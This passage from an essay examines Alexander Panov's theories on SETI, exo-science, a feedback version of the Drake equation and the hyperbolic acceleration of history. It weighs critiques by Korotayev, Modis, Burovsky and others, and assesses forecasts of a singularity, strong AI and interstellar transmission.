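He also thinks the work could last for thousands of years, and that this would be as valuable as anything learned from it, because it would keep the civilisation searching for knowledge. Exo-science would therefore be better at satisfying the curiosity behind science than at replacing its practical uses, since knowing an alien civilisation's history would not help anyone build a power station. It can substitute for science only if a post-singular civilisation needs stability more than new technology, and Panov's account of intensive development implies that it does.

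### The galactic cultural field

The success of relaying depends on how many civilisations take part. In what Panov calls the epoch of silence, a civilisation has very little chance of finding a partner during its lifetime, but in the epoch of contact saturation the chance is close to one. At least one other civilisation will then almost certainly receive and relay each message, so information can outlive the civilisation that produced it.

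The shared information would keep growing and become a galactic cultural field, a fuller version of the relay network in Panov's 2007 chapter. Eventually there would be too much to relay in full, so each civilisation would have to choose what was most valuable. Those choices would shape the field, which would in turn change the civilisations that drew on it. Panov describes the whole as an "umbrella-civilization" that evolves by its own laws.

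### A Drake equation with feedback

To find out how a galaxy might pass from silence to saturation, Panov starts with the formula that the American astronomer Frank Drake devised for the number of civilisations able and willing to communicate:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the rate at which stars form, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the average number of suitable planets in each system. The next three terms are the shares of those planets on which life appears, intelligence develops and communication begins. L is the average time a civilisation communicates.

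Panov (2017), in *Dynamical Generalizations of the Drake Equation*, objects that the formula describes a galaxy in a steady state, whereas ours once had no civilisations at all. He had presented the same model at the 2011 symposium whose papers Dumas and Panov edited. It replaces the fixed quantities with ones that change over time:

n(M, τ, ω, T) = R(M, T − τ − ω) × L_S(M, τ + ω) × B(M, τ) × L_C(M, ω)

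Here n is the density of civilisations that are ω years old when the Galaxy's age is T, and that arose when their star, of mass M, was τ years old. The terms on the right give the rate at which such stars were forming τ + ω years before T, the chance that a star is still shining, the likelihood that a civilisation arose at that point in the star's life, and the chance that it is still communicating. Summing n over all masses and ages gives the total number of civilisations.

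Star formation peaked when the Galaxy's disc was about five billion years old. If Earth is typical, civilisations take roughly another five billion years to appear, so their number would peak later. The disc is now twelve billion years old, which would place the present within that peak.

In this version civilisations still do not affect one another. Panov's main change is to let contact alter L. In *No-linear dynamics and phase transitions in the population of cosmic civilizations*, Panov (2016) distinguishes three types of civilisation. Contact shortens the communicating lives of unsociable civilisations, lengthens those of sociable ones, and does not affect those of neutral ones. He models only the sociable ones.

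Each civilisation has a "quality", q, which averages 1 for those without contacts and rises with contact. A civilisation lasts about 1,000 × q² years, and civilisations A and B can communicate across 400 × (q_A × q_B)^(1/5) light years. If q rises from 1 to 2 for both, each one's lifetime increases from 1,000 to 4,000 years and their range from 400 to about 530 light years. Longer lifetimes mean more civilisations exist at once, and a longer range puts more of them within reach. Both lead to more contact, which raises quality again, until further contact no longer improves it.

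Panov then slowly raises the rate at which new civilisations appear. Up to about 1.35 a year, the Galaxy has fewer than 2,000 civilisations, and even at that rate the chance of finding a partner is only about 5 per cent. Just above it, feedback makes the number of civilisations jump about tenfold, and each has ten partners on average.

Lowering the birth rate below 1.35 again does not restore the silence, because existing contacts keep lifetimes long. Saturation collapses only when the chance of contact has fallen to about one half. Over a range of birth rates, a galaxy can therefore be silent or saturated, depending on its history.

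The figure of 1.35 depends on inputs that Panov had to choose because nobody can measure them. These inputs make the threshold very high. A hundred billion stars formed over twelve billion years is about eight a year, so roughly one star in six would have to produce a sociable civilisation. The threshold would be lower if isolated civilisations lasted longer than 1,000 years. Panov adds that saturation could also begin in one crowded region and spread. The more general result is that a small increase in the number of civilisations could end the silence abruptly. This requires only that contact lengthens civilisations' lives and improves communication strongly enough.

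A saturated galaxy could still seem silent to a newcomer because, Panov argues, the first partner is very hard to find when everyone uses narrow beams. Humans began searching in 1960, so they have searched for less than a tenth of the 1,000 years that even an isolated civilisation has in the model.

### Searching now

Panov does not expect humanity to spend heavily on SETI until most people can see that science is in crisis, and he thinks that point is still far off. He wants astronomers to work on SETI anyway, so that the theory and methods are ready when civilisation needs them. The rule of excess variety leads to the same advice.

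In his 2020 slides, Panov argues that the real search has barely begun, and he rejects the idea that astronomers have searched thoroughly and found nobody. To have a reasonable chance of finding a Type I civilisation, they would need to watch about a million stars continuously with powerful telescopes at every plausible frequency. Since that is hardly practical, he proposes looking for Earthlike planets first and then listening to the best candidates.

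In the 2010 slides Panov goes further and argues that humanity should transmit signals. Silence could mean that the cultural field does not exist or that we have not found it. If every civilisation waits for a signal before sending one, the field will never form. Each should therefore assume no field exists yet and transmit "into the void". Panov thinks we may be among the first civilisations, partly because of his hypothesis of a galaxy-wide origin of life. The psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre had described a similar situation, in which intelligent beings who cannot consult one another act on a moral principle and hope that others do the same.

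The first messages should be simple, such as prime numbers or basic arithmetic, and should be sent at high power and repeated endlessly. Their content hardly matters, because their purpose is to break the silence. Panov concedes that transmitting may not be safe. In his model, one more sender would change little in a galaxy far below the threshold, so the case for transmitting depends on many other civilisations deciding to do the same.

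Panov presents this as a scenario that could be wrong. The crisis in science may be milder than he expects, or other crises may matter more. Two civilisations in the same star cluster might make contact much earlier and go on to become supercivilisations, which rebuild their surroundings on an astronomical scale. The cultural field might also be an "incubator" for supercivilisations. He therefore wants astronomers to look for signs of engineering among the stars as well as for narrow beams.

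Artificial intelligence could be another way out of the information crisis, alongside contact or instead of it. In slides from 2018, Panov saw no sign that strong AI, which would surpass human intelligence in every respect, was possible in the foreseeable future. In *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, Panov, LePoire and colleagues consider both an AI that leaves humanity behind and one that joins with it in a single system. The 2015 article suggests that civilisations might divide into "cybernetic" and "communicative" types. If most became cybernetic, far fewer would search out of a need for outside knowledge, as they do in Panov's scenario.

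## Where other scholars agree and disagree

Gindilis, a prominent supporter of Panov's book, wrote its afterword and had helped to organise Soviet SETI research since the 1960s. In their 2019 survey of a century of Russian SETI, Gindilis and Gurvits cite several of Panov's papers but not the book. They credit him with the most general and rigorous treatment of how many civilisations the Galaxy might hold, and they summarise his theory of a galaxy-wide origin of life without criticising it. Gindilis was hardly neutral, and the survey does not discuss the law of acceleration. Scholars of Big History have examined that law much more closely, working mostly from Panov's articles.

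### Is the acceleration real?

Korotayev, a Moscow researcher who studies the mathematics of long-term social change, had serious doubts when he first saw Panov's list. He objected to the choice of events, their dates and the way Panov described them. He began to take the list seriously only after testing it with a method of his own.

For each turning point, Korotayev divided one year by the number of years until the next turning point, which gives a rate in turning points per year. He then looked for the singularity date that made these rates fit a smooth curve most closely. The best fit for Panov's list was

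rate = 1.886 / x^1.01

where x is the number of years left before 2027. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically the hyperbola that Panov's own formula implies. Two hundred years before the limit it gives about one turning point a century, and two thousand years before the limit about one a millennium. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was 0.9991 out of a possible 1.

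A second list gave almost the same answer. Theodore Modis, a forecaster working in Switzerland, published 28 "canonical milestones" in 2002, running from the Big Bang to the internet. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor, used them in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to support his forecast of runaway technological progress. Korotayev's method fits Modis's list with the curve 2.054 / x^1.003, which puts the singularity in 2029, with an R² of 0.9989.

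Korotayev argues that the two lists are independent. Neither man knew of the other's work, and Panov first read Modis's article in 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Panov's original Russian article cites thirty works, most of them by Russian scientists, and Modis used none of them. Panov's later English version shares one source with Modis, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The lists also have few events in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, a period for which Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven.

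But two authors can cite different books and still draw on the same common knowledge. Five of Panov's events mark the start of a standard geological era or period, and both lists include farming, writing, the fall of Rome, printing and the steam engine. Geologists and historians divide the recent past more finely than the distant past, partly because more evidence of it survives. Events in any list based on their divisions will therefore also be closer together toward the present.

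The near-perfect fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. By the dates that Korotayev took from Panov's Russian article, each phase took up between 38 and 80 per cent of the remaining time, so the largest and smallest shares differ by only about a factor of two. The phases range in length from 2.5 billion years to 41 years, and on a logarithmic scale covering that range, a factor of two is barely visible. Any list whose events become sparser further back in time in roughly this way would give an R² and an exponent close to 1.

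In *Очередная планетарная революция или уникальная сингулярность?* ("Another Planetary Revolution or a Unique Singularity?"), Burovsky (2018) uses a different rule for choosing events, counting only those that created new kinds of landscape or a new scale of energy use on Earth. He finds eight revolutions and doubts that the end of the dinosaurs qualifies as one. The first three intervals between revolutions lasted roughly a billion years each and did not get shorter. The next lasted about 500 million years, then 130 to 190 million, then about 4 million, and the final one lasted 10,000 to 15,000 years. This list supports acceleration in general but counts against Panov's scaling law, because the intervals do not shrink by a constant factor. The second-to-last is about 40 times shorter than the one before it, and the last is about 300 times shorter.

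Burovsky adds that the revolutions themselves take a long time. Farming took 10,000 to 15,000 years to transform western Eurasia, so any single date for it is somewhat arbitrary.

Modis has objected to his own work on the grounds that people remember recent events better than distant ones, so a list of important events may cluster near the present no matter who draws it up or when. A woman once told him that Facebook belonged on his list, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of Facebook, or even the internet, in a thousand years.

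Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, gives two replies. The first is that the greatest events should not be forgotten over time, but this assumes the point at issue. The second is that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and people are unlikely to have forgotten a event of the highest importance in so short a period. This may answer the objection to his forecasts, but it can't answer the objection to a law that is supposed to cover four billion years.

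In the 2025 article, he sorts 128 events into time bins that widen geometrically towards the past, and takes the peak of each cluster as a milestone. This creates a further problem, because such bins tend to produce geometrically spaced dates whatever the events are. The dates can also change substantially. He once dated the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago, but now dates it to 700,000.

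Panov never had a mechanism from which to calculate his law. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, propose one. New things often arise when people or natural processes combine old things, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of things available. If M is the number of milestones so far, their model makes the rate of new ones

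dM/dt ≈ ν × e^(βM)

where ν sets the timescale and β depends on how often combinations succeed. The solution is a rate of 1/(β(t* − t)), which is Panov's hyperbola again. The model fits both lists. But its authors know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, and so they allow every possible combination. It is hard to see what it would mean for the Cambrian explosion to combine with the fall of Rome.

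They also doubt that the singularity date means much. The model reaches infinity only if time is continuous, whereas if time advances in steps, growth is explosive but always finite. This objection hardly affects Panov's argument, because he never expected an infinite rate. A more serious problem is that the model omits the limits, such as scarce resources, that would slow a civilisation down. The date when the curve becomes infinite therefore has no particular connection with when those limits take effect.

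The date of the singularity is also very hard to estimate, because it depends heavily on the last observation. Bellina and colleagues repeat an example in which Charlemagne and Napoleon each use the world population data of his own time. Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon one only 30 years ahead. Panov's list has a similar weakness, as Panov estimated 2004 from it while Korotayev estimated 2027.

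The population example comes from Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who found in 1960 that world population had grown along a hyperbola since the year 1. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Korotayev regards the match with his own dates as largely a coincidence, but he thinks the two curves are connected. Alexey Fomin had calculated that population grew about 2.5 to 2.8 times between one turning point and the next, close to the factor by which successive phases shortened. Korotayev explains the connection by arguing that more people produce more inventions, which then support more people.

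Bellina and colleagues say that treating the two curves as one process is a mistake, because one describes the number of people and the other the rate of events. Korotayev had already drawn that distinction, and Fomin's result would explain how the two could be linked. But Fomin's result applies only to human history and doesn't explain why the same rule would have held for bacteria and reptiles.

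### What happens at the limit?

In a 2005 article that Burovsky quotes, Panov said it was completely inevitable that the regular acceleration of history would stop in the foreseeable future. Korotayev agrees. He also expects an inflection, after which evolution will slow down for a long time, and thinks the slowdown has already begun. His main evidence is that world population stopped following a hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, half a century before the curve would have reached infinity. He also cites studies that find slower economic and technological growth in recent decades.

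Population may be a poor guide to other trends, however. Heylighen (2007) suggests in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* that hyperbolic growth may have moved from the number of people to their "human potential", meaning their health, wealth and education.

Modis expects complexity to decline, not just to grow more slowly. Because he cannot measure complexity directly, Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, assumes that all his milestones are about equally important, and treats a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A short gap then means a large addition of complexity, so his complexity figures contain no information beyond the dates. In the 2025 article he fits these figures to a bell-shaped curve that peaks about now, with an R² of 0.985. A curve that rises to infinity can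 also fit the past well, because the two curves diverge only at the last few points.

In his 2017 article, Nazaretyan compares the coming transition to the origin of life and describes three possible outcomes. Civilisation could decay until the Earth is as lifeless as the Moon. It could settle for a while at its present level, though he thinks it would eventually collapse. Or it could become still more complex and begin to influence the cosmos. He had once put humanity's chances of surviving the century at about even, but by 2017 he thought this too optimistic, because the appetite for war had returned and the means of destruction were getting cheaper.

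He takes his mid-century date from calculations by Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil, which he describes as unanimous. Korotayev points out that they are not, because Snooks did not calculate a singularity, Kurzweil did not extrapolate the curve mathematically, and Panov's calculation gave 2004.

Burovsky sees nothing unique in the next transition. He says that if an armoured fish could have written books, it too would have marvelled at how steeply the curve rose in its own time. In his view, we may be approaching a ninth revolution, may already have passed through it, or may only be finishing the industrial one, and nobody can calculate the date. His example is a good warning about perspective, but it does not refute Panov's argument, because a fish that applied Panov's formula to the events before its time would have put the limit hundreds of millions of years ahead, not a few decades.

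Kurzweil expects progress to speed up rather than slow down. He argues that machines will surpass people once computers are more powerful than all human brains together, and that technology will then advance faster than anyone can predict. The table shows the status of the various dates as of December 2026.

| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Panov: regular acceleration ends | 2004 ± 15 years | The margin of error ended in 2019 |
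| Von Foerster: population curve reaches infinity | 13 November 2026 | Passed, long after population had left the curve |
| Korotayev, from Panov's list | 2027 | Begins in a few weeks |
| Korotayev, from Modis's list | 2029 | Still ahead |
| Modis: next milestone after the internet | 2033 | He counts AI, which he dates to 2023, and expects another in 2050–2052 |
| Kurzweil: technological singularity | 2045 | Still ahead |
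| Nazaretyan: fork between futures | Around 2050 | Still ahead |

Part of this can already be checked. If Korotayev's curve for Panov's list had continued after the event of 1991, further turning points would have come in about 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2025. Modis, who still compiles such lists, has added only one turning point since the internet. A determined reader could find some event for each of the four dates, but that would mainly show how easy it is to fill such a list with hindsight. Panov and Korotayev both expected the phases to stop shortening on schedule, and they seem to have done so, though the same would be true if there had never been a schedule.

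### Panov on artificial intelligence

Panov warns against confusing his singularity with Kurzweil's. In his October 2018 slides, he saw no prospect of strong AI, but he set a high standard for it. It would have to surpass the collective intelligence of all humanity at its best.

Panov first argued that faster computers alone would not outthink people, because someone must also know how to program them. In 1975 Shklovsky predicted that machines would outthink people within a few decades. Computers had since become about ten billion times faster, but Panov saw no such machines. Biologists had mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny worm, yet programmers could simulate little more than its movements. Panov also suspected that the brain is far more powerful than Kurzweil assumed. Counting signals between neurons gives about 10¹⁶ operations a second, but if protein molecules inside the neurons also process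 information, the figure could be 10²⁶.

Panov also draws on the mathematician Roger Penrose, who holds that no ordinary computer can match human understanding. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argues that a mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true, and so cannot be following such rules. Panov calls this a theorem and infers that the brain must use quantum processes. But Penrose's argument requires more than Gödel proved, because the mathematician can be sure of the statement only if the rules are known to be consistent. Nobody has shown this for the rules behind human reasoning, if there are any.

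By December 2026, AI systems have helped solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there.

This is not yet strong AI by Panov's standard, but his forecast now looks weak. He listed neural networks and deep learning among methods that might be inadequate in principle, but these systems use both and run on ordinary computers. Penrose could still be right about understanding, but machines can evidently make discoveries whether or not he is. AI is therefore a more plausible way out of the information crisis than it seemed in 2018.

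### Must survivors be benign and talkative?

Nazaretyan supplied the theory behind Panov's exo-humanism but was less confident about its implications. He agreed that only civilisations able to restrain their aggression could reach a cosmic stage, but as a psychologist he suspected there might be a limit to how far minds can restrain themselves. Tribes, nations and religions have held together through shared hostility to outsiders, and people who go too long without real danger get bored and look for it. If all intelligent beings are like this, every civilisation eventually destroys itself, which would explain why we have found no sign of them.

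His observation about outsiders is a problem for Panov even if some civilisations survive, because a society could keep the peace at home by turning its hostility outwards, which is the reverse of exo-humanism. The record on Earth doesn't settle the matter. Nazaretyan counted about 500,000 violent deaths a year between 2000 and 2010, roughly 7 for every 100,000 people. He considered this the lowest rate in history, but saw the situation get worse from 2011.

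He also thought that very few civilisations would pass the test, and perhaps only one. Panov's cultural field needs a great many.

Soviet astronomers had long disagreed about what survivors would be like. According to Gindilis and Gurvits, the radio astronomer Vsevolod Troitsky argued, much as Panov later did, that a civilisation has to protect the space around its star and so could not run the enormous transmitters of Types II and III. Kardashev allowed for civilisations that control 10³⁸ watts, about the output of a galaxy. He expected them to gather their resources in a few places, a process he called urbanisation. Such survivors would be powerful but few, and would have less use for a network of distant partners. By 1975, Shklovsky was arguing that ours might be the only civilisation.

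Troitsky also proposed a theory similar to Panov's, in which life began only once, at the same time on every suitable planet in the universe. If civilisations have limited lifetimes, their number must then fall towards zero, because no new ones replace those that die out. Panov's theory of a galaxy-wide origin of life avoids this conclusion only because planets that become habitable later can still receive life from space.

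Panov has had more support on whether humanity should transmit. Russian researchers at a 2005 conference on SETI concluded that it was necessary to send signals as well as search for them. Alexander Zaitsev led four campaigns from a planetary radar at Evpatoria in Crimea between 1999 and 2008, and both he and Gindilis defended the practice against critics who thought it dangerous. The campaigns came to sixteen sessions and about 41 hours of transmission, far short of the endless repetition that Panov recommends. They do not directly test his theory, because humanity is not a post-singular civilisation, but they show that a civilisation can have the equipment to transmit, and scientists who want to use it, and still be silent almost all the time.
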